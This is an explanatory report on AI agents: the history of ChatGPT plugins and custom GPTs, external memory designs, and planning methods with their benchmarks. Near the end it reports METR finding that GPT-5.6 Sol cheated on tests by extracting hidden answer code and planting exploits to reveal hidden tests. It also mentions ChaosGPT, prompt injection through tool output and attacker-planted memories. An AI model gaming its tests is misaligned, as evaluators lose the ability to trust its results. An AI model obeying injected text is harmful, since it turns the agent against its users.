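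Within three months, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said that plugins lacked *product-market fit*, meaning that demand was too weak to sustain them. He made the remark in an interview with Humanloop, a software company. OpenAI later asked for the article to be taken down, according to Gizmodo, so the remark survives only in second-hand accounts. Willison repeated it on 8 June 2023 and said it matched his experience. He used OpenAI's browser and code interpreter every day but had not made a habit of using any plugin from an outside developer.

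Willison also quoted the writer Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer a model towards it through chat alone. A railway's website, for example, can show all of a day's departures and prices side by side and let the traveller sort them, whereas a chat has to present the same options in sentences. Chat is more likely to help when a question involves several services, as when the traveller also wants the fare in another currency and a restaurant near the station.

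According to a guide from MIT Sloan, a business school, users had to install each plugin from a store, which sometimes meant creating an account with the company behind it. They then had to open a menu and switch on up to three plugins per session, so they had to guess which services a conversation would need before it began. The guide warned that even then, ChatGPT might not use the plugins they had chosen.

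This is weak evidence that plugins were a large commercial failure. It consists of a withdrawn interview, one experienced user's habits and a plausible argument about interfaces, with no figures on how often people used individual plugins. OpenAI's later decisions are stronger evidence, because the company could see those figures and chose to replace the product.

### Function calling, custom GPTs and the end of plugins

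The first alternative, for developers, came on 13 June 2023, when OpenAI added *function calling* to its API with new versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company had fine-tuned both models to detect when a request needed a function and to write a call that matched the function's declared inputs. In one example, "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" becomes a call to `send_email`, with fields for the recipient and the text. In another, a question about a company's top ten customers becomes a call with a start date, an end date and a limit.

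Function calling let other companies put OpenAI's model inside their own products, whereas plugins had put their services inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI controlled the interface. A railway could add the model to its own app, next to its timetable and payment page, and decide which functions to offer. It also became responsible for safety. OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection through a tool's output was still unsolved, and advised developers to use only trusted tools and to have users confirm any action with real-world effects.

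In November 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs as a replacement for plugins, aimed at ordinary users. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* defines them as versions of ChatGPT configured for a specific purpose, which can combine instructions, reference material and selected capabilities. Making one required no programming, but builders who knew how could add "actions" that called an outside API, much as plugins did. On 6 November, the day of its developer conference, OpenAI also removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen.

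Some plugin developers were angry. In *Are plugins no longer available?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one who built plugins for clients wished the store had stayed open until the new marketplace was ready. Others had found only a short notice in OpenAI's documentation, which said the GPT marketplace would "supersede the plugin store". Gizmodo reported that Logan Kilpatrick, who managed OpenAI's relations with developers, told another unhappy developer in a tweet that plugins "aren't going away yet". In a separate tweet, he wrote that he expected most people to move to GPTs once the new store opened, which it did in January 2024.

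OpenAI then set the closing dates. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install plugins or start conversations with them, though they could continue existing conversations until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, another forum post, which copied the dates from OpenAI's help page. Zapier, one of the twelve launch partners, gave its customers the same dates. OpenAI attributed the decision to the adoption of GPTs and said that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*.

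### Weak models or a poor product?

If GPTs could do everything that plugins could, OpenAI had kept the basic ability and changed the product built around it, which suggests that the company saw the main fault in the product's design. Willison's experience also suggests that the models were not the main problem. He relied on the browser and code interpreter daily, so the models of 2023 could use at least some tools well. But OpenAI had built those two tools itself and may have trained the model on them specifically, which it could hardly do for every outside plugin.

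There is also direct evidence that the early models had room to improve. In June 2023 OpenAI presented function calling as a more reliable way to connect its models to tools, and in July it reported "significant improvement on calling functions" in the newer GPT-4. It gave no accuracy figures with either statement, so the size of the problem in March is unknown. MIT Sloan's warning that ChatGPT might ignore an enabled plugin also fits this explanation, although a model should ignore a plugin it doesn't need.

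Limited context may have been another weakness. The commenter who disagreed with Mowshowitz estimated that many plugin descriptions took more than 1,000 tokens, or about an eighth of the context window. But the window may have been several times larger than that estimate assumed. Another user in the same discussion had a conversation of more than 18,000 tokens with the plugin model, and a file from the beginning still seemed to be in context. That user also pointed out that a plugin took up no space until someone switched it on.

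Custom GPTs offer a partial test of the design explanation, because they changed the product while the models stayed broadly similar. The results were mixed at best. In *GPTs updates. What can we expect in the future?*, a member of OpenAI's forum wrote that people enjoyed building GPTs for themselves but rarely used other people's. This is one person's impression, but OpenAI has since decided to retire custom GPTs too. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, lets some organisations keep them until 11 February 2027, and recommends plugins as the replacement.

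The plugins it recommends are a new system. OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers for a ChatGPT directory in December 2025, as VentureBeat reported, and on 9 July 2026 it replaced that directory with a Plugin Directory, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). The three designs differ mainly in what they package and in who has to choose it:

| | Plugins of 2023 | Custom GPTs | Plugins of 2026 |
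|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | A connection to an outside service | Instructions, reference material and selected capabilities | Skills (written instructions), connected apps, or both |
| How a conversation uses one | The user switches it on beforehand | The user opens a separate version of ChatGPT | ChatGPT uses an installed plugin when it is relevant, or the user names it |
| Combining services | Up to three plugins | Whatever the builder included | Several plugins in one conversation |

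Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) explains the problem with custom GPTs, the middle design. Each GPT packaged its own instructions, knowledge and connections together, so a company with a hundred GPTs that all used the same customer database had to set up the connection a hundred times. With the new plugins, a company can connect the database once and add separate instructions for each kind of work. The article compares the new plugins to installing several programs on one computer, and custom GPTs to buying a new computer for every task.

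The return of plugins shows that OpenAI still sees value in bringing outside services into ChatGPT, and suggests that some users may want them there. It does not show which cause mattered more in 2023, because both the models and the product have changed since then. The number of plugins in the directory also does not show how many people use them.

The new design suggests that the two causes were closely connected. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant to a request, and may suggest others during a conversation. In 2023 users made much of this choice manually, and the guesswork was tiresome. Automatic selection removes that guesswork, but it only works if the model can recognise which of many tools a request calls for. Connected apps now have their own settings for which actions need approval.

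## Memory kept outside the model

A travel plugin can look up tomorrow's fares for ChatGPT, but it has no record that a customer missed a connection in Innsbruck last spring. The model can take that into account only if other software recorded it and now adds it to the context window. Developers call the store of such records, together with the means of searching it, an agent's memory.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-4's original context window held about 140 short messages. A million-token window now holds more than a hundred times as much text. If the history is short, the harness can resend all of it. But an agent that works for months will outgrow any fixed window, its recall gets worse as the window fills, and every resent token costs money. In *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), replaying all earlier transcripts to a customer-service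 agent made even its simplest tasks cost 2.7 times as much as they did without memory.

Agents need to keep different kinds of information. "The customer missed her connection on 4 May" records an event, "the customer travels second class" states a fact, and a tested program for rebooking a missed train is a learned procedure. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) calls these episodic, semantic and procedural memory, terms from psychology. It describes procedures as much riskier for an agent to write than the other two, because a bad one can introduce bugs or let the agent bypass its designers' intentions.

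*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should keep a fact until newer evidence replaces it, but let an experience fade unless it turns out to be part of a lasting pattern. Many systems store facts and experiences in the same way.

### Generative Agents: a scored record of events

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Each character has a *memory stream*, a list of its observations in ordinary sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty." The list soon becomes too long for the prompt. Summarising all of it produced bland answers, so the researchers had software pick out the entries that matter at each moment, using a score:

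score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

*Recency* is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. The language model rates *importance* from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up) when the memory enters the stream. *Relevance* is the cosine of the angle between the *embeddings* of the memory and the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine is higher when the two texts are about similar things. The software rescales each component so that its lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. All three weights α are 1.

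Suppose a baker called Nora is choosing a birthday cake for her neighbour Emil, and her stream holds just three memories. The memories, ratings and similarities here are invented, and each cell gives the raw value followed by the rescaled one:

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora is wiping the counter | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
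| Emil tells Nora he is allergic to nuts | 60 | 0.740 → 0.35 | 7 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.10 |
| The landlord ends the bakery's lease | 100 | 0.606 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 1.25 |

The allergy correctly ranks first. But if Emil's remark were 100 hours old and the landlord's news 40, the news about the lease would score higher, 1.80 to 1.75, although it has nothing to do with cake. In practice, the software puts as many of the top memories into the prompt as will fit, so a small ranking error like this often does no harm.

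Retrieval alone was not enough for some questions. When asked which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, a student called Klaus chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he saw often but barely knew. The researchers added *reflection*, which starts when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150. This happened two or three times a day. The model reads the 100 latest memories and proposes three broad questions about them. Software retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions, citing the entries it used. The conclusions go into the stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

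To test the design, the team interviewed the characters with different parts of the stream blocked. They also asked crowdworkers to write answers in character. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings, much as chess federations do with results:

| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
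| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without any of the memory stream | 21.21 |

Removing the plain observations caused the largest single drop in the ratings, 4.43 points. Removing reflection lowered them by about 3 points. The ratings measure believability, though, and a believable answer can be wrong. For example, one character described her neighbour Adam Smith, an economist, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

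*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most memory systems based on retrieval still use this score.

### MemGPT: moving text in and out of the window

In Smallville, fixed software selected what the model would read. In MemGPT, Packer and colleagues left much of that choice to the model. They took the idea from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the computer has by moving data between fast memory and the disk. MemGPT's context window corresponds to the fast memory.

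The context window has three sections. The first holds fixed instructions, including how to use the memory tools. The second is a small notepad that the model can edit only through tool calls. The third is a queue of recent messages and tool results. Outside the window, one database automatically keeps every message, and another holds any text the model saves.

With GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens, software would add a warning to the queue when the text reaches about 5,700 tokens, or 70 percent of the window. The model can then save what matters, for example by calling a tool that writes "travels second class" on the notepad. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth. It replaces them at the front of the queue with a new summary, made from the previous summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in the database, where the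 model can search them with another tool call. The model can also add a flag to a call so that it runs again as soon as the result arrives, which lets it search several times before it replies.

The researchers tested this with questions about details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1 percent correctly on its own and 92.5 percent with MemGPT. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much less, rising from 38.7 to 66.9 percent.

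The comparison favors MemGPT because the models without it saw only a summary of the earlier conversations, while MemGPT could search the originals. Each conversation had about a dozen messages, so at the researchers' estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five would total about 3,000 tokens and would have fit in GPT-4's window. The test therefore shows that searching the original text works better than reading a summary of it, but not that MemGPT works better than reading everything.

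### Voyager: a library of working programs

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave a Minecraft-playing agent a memory for procedures, stored as a library of programs. Players of the game gather materials and craft tools, and simple tools make better ones possible. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's position and belongings, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a JavaScript program for it. Software runs the program in the game and returns error reports and messages, such as one saying that the agent needs two more planks, which GPT-4 uses to revise the program. A separate GPT-4 agent judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the program goes into the library. If four rounds of writing fail, the agent tries another task.

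GPT-3.5 writes a short description of each program, and software stores the description's embedding so that the program is easy to find again. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general plan, and software finds the five programs whose descriptions best match the plan and the state of the game. GPT-4 receives these programs in its prompt and can call them in the new program it writes, which lets it build complicated skills from simpler ones.

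Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. But those agents lacked several of its other parts as well. A better measure of the library is Voyager with and without it. The table gives the average number of rounds each version needed, with the number of successful runs out of three. For the last four tasks, the agent started in a new world with no belongings:

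| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 (3) | 7 (3) |
| Stone tool | 11 (3) | 9 (3) |
| Iron tool | 21 (3) | 29 (3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1) | none (0) |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 (3) | 36 (2) |
| Golden sword, new world | 18 (3) | 30 (3) |
| Lava bucket, new world | 21 (3) | 27 (3) |
| Compass, new world | 18 (3) | 26 (3) |

Voyager's library made little difference at the start, when it held few programs, but saved 22 to 47 percent of the rounds in the new worlds. It also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve attempts at the new-world tasks on its own but succeeded in four with the library. Three runs per task is a small sample. Other parts of Voyager also mattered a great deal. Proposing tasks at random cut the number of items found by 93 percent, and removing the agent that checks for success cut it by 73 percent.

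The library required no changes to GPT-4. The written skills that people now publish for agents are also reusable procedures stored outside the model.

### Summaries, files and fact stores

By late 2026 developers had several ways to keep an agent going when its context window fills. The most common is *context summarisation*, also called compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and the harness restarts it with the original task and the summary. Mishra and Mishra describe a rolling summary as the default in popular agent frameworks such as LangChain. A cheaper method, masking, replaces old tool results with placeholders but keeps the record of the agent's actions. Both methods discard details before anyone knows which ones the agent will need.

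Agents increasingly use ordinary files to keep memory between sessions. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a folder of markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks) that the agent reads, writes and reorganises with general file tools. Coding agents keep such notes in files like CLAUDE.md. People can open and correct the files. The game-playing agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has one file for events and another for facts. After each reset, it receives the whole fact file but only a one-line summary of each event, and it can open the full entries when needed.

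Other companies sell purpose-built memory systems. *Mem++* (2026) describes three well-known designs. Mem0 has a model extract facts from each new message, compare them with similar stored facts, and add, update or delete entries. Zep builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them, and marks a relation as invalid when a later fact contradicts it. A-Mem stores each interaction as a note with keywords, tags and a description. MemGPT's creators also still use its approach in their commercial product, Letta. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists Letta tools that let the model edit its notepad and search its archive.

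### Is ordinary search enough?

*Mem0* (2025), the system's own paper, claimed to beat all existing memory systems on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long invented conversations. Letta disputed the comparison, saying it could not tell how Mem0 had run MemGPT on the test. In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), Letta put the conversations in a file and gave search tools to an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small model. The agent scored 74.0 percent, compared with the 68.5 percent Mem0 had reported for its best version.

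Letta was testing its own product against a rival's published figure. The test also involved more than ordinary file search, because Letta's software embeds every file and the agent had to begin with a search by meaning. Letta explains the result by saying that agents learn to use file tools well in training and can keep rewording a search until it works.

*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that worked without embeddings. It searched unaltered chat logs by keyword for up to four rounds, could narrow a search by date, and saw the messages on either side of each match. The agent averaged 58.2 percent on about 2,800 questions. The best purpose-built system, HippoRAG 2, averaged 53.2 percent, while Mem0 and Zep averaged 25.1 and 26.6. A single keyword search with no agent in control scored 48.8 percent, well above most of the purpose-built systems.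 All the systems used GPT-4o mini, but Li and colleagues took the competing systems' scores from an earlier paper rather than rerunning them.

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, ran all the methods themselves. Their system summarises old context but also copies every message and tool result into a plain text log. After the first summary, the agent can search the log with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, much as programmers do with a standard command called grep. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter model separately with each method and gave it a window of 32,768 tokens. Scores are in percent:

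| Test | Summary only | Masking | MemGPT-style memory | Summary and searchable log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling exact values from a long stream | 13.9 | 20.7 | 99.9 | 97.4 |
| Finding and counting entries in service logs | 6.6 | 6.6 | 50.0 | 95.3 |
| Researching three questions in one session | 38.1 | 34.8 | 39.9 | 46.9 |
| Explaining a recorded task afterwards | 45.2 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

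The log helps most when a question asks for an exact detail that a summary would leave out. Questions about a recorded task often concern causes or changes, which a summary can keep. On those questions, the log added almost nothing while using 2.3 times as many tokens as the summary alone. On research questions, the lead of the agent with the log may be due as much to training as to memory. Before training, that agent scored 40.9 percent and the summary-only agent scored 45.2 percent. Training raised the first score and lowered the second.

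Organising an agent's files well seems to reduce the work of searching them without improving its answers. *Filesystem-Based Memory* found that well-organised folders roughly halved the work of retrieval from large collections, but didn't improve the answers of any agent it tested. *Librarian Agents* (2026) got a similar result by moving all of an agent's files into one flat folder. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 57.7 percent against 55.9, but the agent used about 50 percent more tokens to find files. Putting files in the wrong folders lowered accuracy to 51.7 percent, though each accuracy figure has a standard error of almost three points.

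The benchmarks are limited tests of memory. According to Memori Labs, which makes a competing system, a LoCoMo history is only about 26,000 tokens. A modern model can read all of it at once, so LoCoMo scores are little guide to how a system handles histories that don't fit. LongMemEval's histories run to about 115,000 tokens, and only BEAM's, at up to 10 million, are clearly too long for a million-token window. Mem0 objects that testing retrieval alone doesn't show whether a system replaces outdated memories, and that testing with one invented user can't show whether one person's memories leak into another's answers. Letta agrees that LoCoMo tests retrieval more than memory.

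The effect of the memory is also hard to separate from the skill of the agent using it. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) points out that an agent with a command line writes its own searches, so a good score may reflect the agent's skill as much as the storage method. Many of these tests also use a language model to mark the answers. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), which reports good results for agents that arrange their own notes, acknowledges that it did not systematically check its model judges against human judges.

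For finding a particular detail in an old conversation, though, the evidence favours keeping the original text and letting a capable agent search it. A purpose-built system is worth paying for only if it outperforms that approach.

### When memory misleads

The simplest failure is to retrieve the wrong thing. In Smallville, a character called Tom recalled that he had planned to discuss the election at Isabella's party, but not the conversation in which he had heard about the party, so he said he wasn't sure there was a party. A keyword search for "refund" misses a message in which the customer asked for her money back. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such failures are hard to notice. A broken tool returns an error message, but an agent that has lost a record gives a slightly worse answer and may have no indication that the record exists.

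Agents don't always use the right memory even when they are given it. Mishra and Mishra built a test in which an agent has to act on facts from earlier sessions, for instance by refunding an agreed amount. In some tasks the fact changes, and only the latest version is correct. Embedding search gave the agent the latest value in 55 of these cases, but the agent used it in only 30. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.

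Changed facts caused trouble for search in particular. An old address and a new one are about equally similar to the question "Where does the customer live?", and nothing in an embedding shows which came later. In Mishra and Mishra's first round of tests, with the small model GPT-4.1 mini, success on changed facts varied by type of work:

| Memory | Success on changed facts, percent |
|---|---|
| Search by embeddings | 35 to 70 |
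| Fact store that overwrites old values | 75 to 100 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70 to 100 |
| Both search and fact store | 50 to 80 |
| All earlier transcripts, in order | 95 to 100 |

Adding search to the fact store made it worse, because the search brought back old values that the store had replaced. The summary did well here because each rewrite tends to keep the current state of things and drop the rest. This helps when an address has changed, but it also explains why the summary did badly in Yang and colleagues' tests, since rewriting tends to lose details such as a single line in a service log. The researchers tested their own versions of each design, so the figures do not rank commercial products.

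*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) notes that a log that keeps everything accumulates outdated and repeated entries as it grows, but that more elaborate structures are harder to correct. Every system that Li and colleagues compared did poorly on questions about facts that depend on other changed facts. Their own system did best, scoring 8.8 percent.

A false note in an agent's memory, whether an honest mistake or planted by an attacker, can come back in every later session, while a wrong answer in a chat leaves the model's context when the session ends. Reflection can make this worse by drawing new conclusions from an old false one. Voyager tested programs before storing them, which guards against some of these errors, but its checker was fallible and once failed to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

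One remedy is to keep the evidence with the conclusion. Park and colleagues stored each reflection with pointers to the memories it was based on. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) similarly links each procedural lesson to the run that produced it, so that the agent can review what happened before applying the lesson. The agent still has to check the old run and interpret it correctly. Software can confirm that a note cites a real record, as *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* observes, but it cannot guarantee that the note is true.

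## Planning over many steps

Memory gives an agent a record of what has happened so far. To finish a long job, the agent also has to decide what to do, in what order, and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. In spring 2023, two small open-source programs tried to get GPT-4 to do this with little more than a to-do list.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who wrote code as a hobby, based BabyAGI on his working day. He told Fast Company Middle East that he starts with the first item on his list, adds tasks as the day goes on, and reorders the list at night. According to Fortune (2023), he had first imagined an autonomous startup founder, and a friend came up with the name BabyAGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

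Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describe the program as a loop of task creation, execution and prioritisation. The user states an objective. The model carries out the first task on the list, and software stores the result as an embedding so that later tasks can retrieve it. The model then proposes new tasks based on the result and reorders the list, and the loop starts again.

Toran Bruce Richards's AutoGPT also worked from a single high-level goal, but it could search the web and use other tools. It became extremely popular within weeks. The Center for AI Safety worried that such programs limited human oversight and were a step towards dangerous autonomous AI. One user had already told a version called ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity". It ran a few Google searches, found the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon, and tweeted about it.

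The Center also noted that these agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes, which is unsurprising given the design of the loop. Suppose the objective is to find the cheapest way for two adults to get from Vienna to Zurich, and the first task is "Research train fares". Nakajima's original version did not act on the model's responses, so the result would be a paragraph about fares that the model had made up or partly recalled from its training data, and the software would store it as a finding. The model might then propose "Research discount cards" and, a few rounds later, "Investigate railcards", because its prompt included only the earlier results that a search had retrieved. Each new list builds on the last, so a minor side task can grow into most of the work, and no step in the loop tests whether the objective has been met.

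AutoGPT executed its commands, so the model had real results to work with. But the model still judged its own progress, and a long run soon filled the small context windows of the time.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will fail at many long tasks. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 20, that is about 36 percent.

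| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half of all tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95 to 99 percent removes four fifths of its errors and lets it manage tasks five times as long. This is one reason agents can seem to improve suddenly on long jobs while their scores on short ones barely change.

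Checking helps even more. Suppose software checks each step and lets the agent retry once if the check fails. If the check catches a share c of the failures and never rejects good work, each step ends up correct with probability

q = p + (1 − p) · c · p

With p = 0.95 and a perfect check, q is 0.9975, and the 20-step task succeeds 95 percent of the time. If the check catches only half the failures, the task succeeds 59 percent of the time, and most of the benefit of checking is lost.

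Real steps aren't independent, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Errors that spread through the context lower it on long tasks, and a retry by the same model may repeat the same mistake. If only half of the retries work, the 20-step task succeeds 60 percent of the time instead of 95, even with a perfect check.

On the other hand, failures often cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose that in half of all tasks every step is certain to succeed, and in the other half each step succeeds 90 percent of the time. The average is still 95 percent per step, but 56 percent of the 20-step tasks now succeed. An agent can also notice an early mistake and repair it later, unless the mistake can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

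### Four ways to plan

The simplest method is to have the model write the whole plan before the harness runs any of it. The user can then read and correct the plan, and the model doesn't have to plan again at every step. But some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In the Vienna example, the agent needed the fare to determine which exchange rate to look up.

ReAct chooses each action after seeing the latest observation. This helps it adapt to unexpected results, but a model that decides one step at a time can drift from its original goal. Many agents therefore write a plan at the start and revise it when a result doesn't fit.

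A third method compares several plans. In a survey of reasoning in agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) call ReAct greedy because it commits to one thought and one action at a time. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) instead treats partial lines of reasoning as branches of a tree, estimates how promising each one is, and searches for the path with the highest total value. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4 percent of the puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 74 percent when it kept the five most promising partial solutions at each stage.

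The search grows quickly with the number of steps, since three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 possible plans. The agent also has to be able to undo steps, which it can do by discarding a line of arithmetic or restoring an old copy of a program, but not after sending an email.

The fourth method, *LLM+P* (2023), gives the search to a classical planner, a kind of program that artificial intelligence researchers developed long before language models. The model only translates. Suppose a user writes: "Block C is on block A. A and B are on the table. I want A on B, and B on C." The model turns this into a formal language called PDDL:

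```lisp
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

A person has already written a second file with the rules. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The planner searches for a sequence of moves that obeys the rules and reaches the goal: move C to the table, put B on C, then put A on B. If it started with the first goal and put A on B, it would have to undo that move to get B onto C. The model then translates the plan back into English.

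In the *LLM+P* experiments, this method found optimal plans for most problems, while GPT-4 alone usually failed to find a working plan. The translation is the weak point. If the model left out `(clear b)`, the planner would treat B as covered and find no solution. If it swapped two blocks in the goal, the planner would return a valid plan for the wrong tower. The method also depends on complete rules and known facts, and nobody has written a rule file for tasks such as arranging a conference or fixing an unfamiliar program.

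### Do language models plan?

The best-known argument that language models can't plan on their own is in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues. They argued that a model does about the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. Planning can require an enormous search, so a model that produces a plan straight away is probably retrieving something similar from its training data.

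Their group's experiments fit this account. GPT-4 solved about 34 percent of 600 block-stacking problems. The researchers then renamed the actions, for example changing "pick up" to "attack", but left the underlying problems unchanged. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, but GPT-4's score fell to 4 percent at best.

Models were also poor at checking plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 block problems. It solved 40 without any criticism, 55 with a second copy of GPT-4 as critic, and 88 with a conventional program that simulated each plan and reported errors. The GPT-4 critic approved 38 of 45 faulty plans. A check that catches 7 failures in 45 would raise the success rate on the 20-step task above from 36 percent to only about 42 percent.

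Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan, outside verifiers test it, and the model tries again using their error reports. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of the ordinary block problems and 70 percent of problems about moving packages, but only about 10 percent of the renamed block problems.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, weaken the argument about computation because they can use more tokens on harder problems. In 2024 Kambhampati's group found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary block problems and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. Its score dropped to about 24 percent on problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it often produced plans for problems that had no solution. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard problems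 as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Renaming still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, but by less than in earlier studies.

These results make it hard to argue that language models can't plan at all, unless "plan" means using an algorithm that guarantees a correct answer. But renaming still affects their performance, which suggests that they rely partly on familiar wording. The practical advice to use outside checks has held up well, and such checks are now a standard part of software agents.

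### Lists and tests in 2026

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex still write to-do lists. For a request to add a "cheapest day" filter to a railway's website, one might look like this:

```text
[x] Find the code that sorts fares
[x] Write a test that fails without the filter
[ ] Add the filter
[ ] Run all the tests
[ ] Update the help page
```

The list resembles BabyAGI's, but the agent's commands run in a real copy of the program, and the tests return evidence that the model did not write. If the filter breaks the payment page, a good test fails and the agent can go back. The list also reminds the model of the goal after the harness has summarised older context, and some items can go to subagents. The list explains only part of the improvement, because newer models have also had much more training on this kind of work.

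Tests lose their value if the agent can cheat. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

The best evidence about long tasks in real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company on their own:

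| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If a task were a chain of independent steps, doubling its length would square the chance of success. October's 46 percent success rate would fall to 21 percent, but the actual rate was 35 percent. Differences between tasks, agents' repair of earlier mistakes, and researchers' choices about which long tasks to hand over could all explain the higher rate.

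Difficulty depends on the type of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggled to plan experiments, and that work that looked finished could need substantial correction.

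### METR's time horizon

METR turns the question of length into a single number. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50 percent time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A hypothetical agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.7 would succeed on about 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. These lengths are how long a person would take, and the agent may take much less time.

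Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the readings up to Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the two after it:

| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours |
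| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

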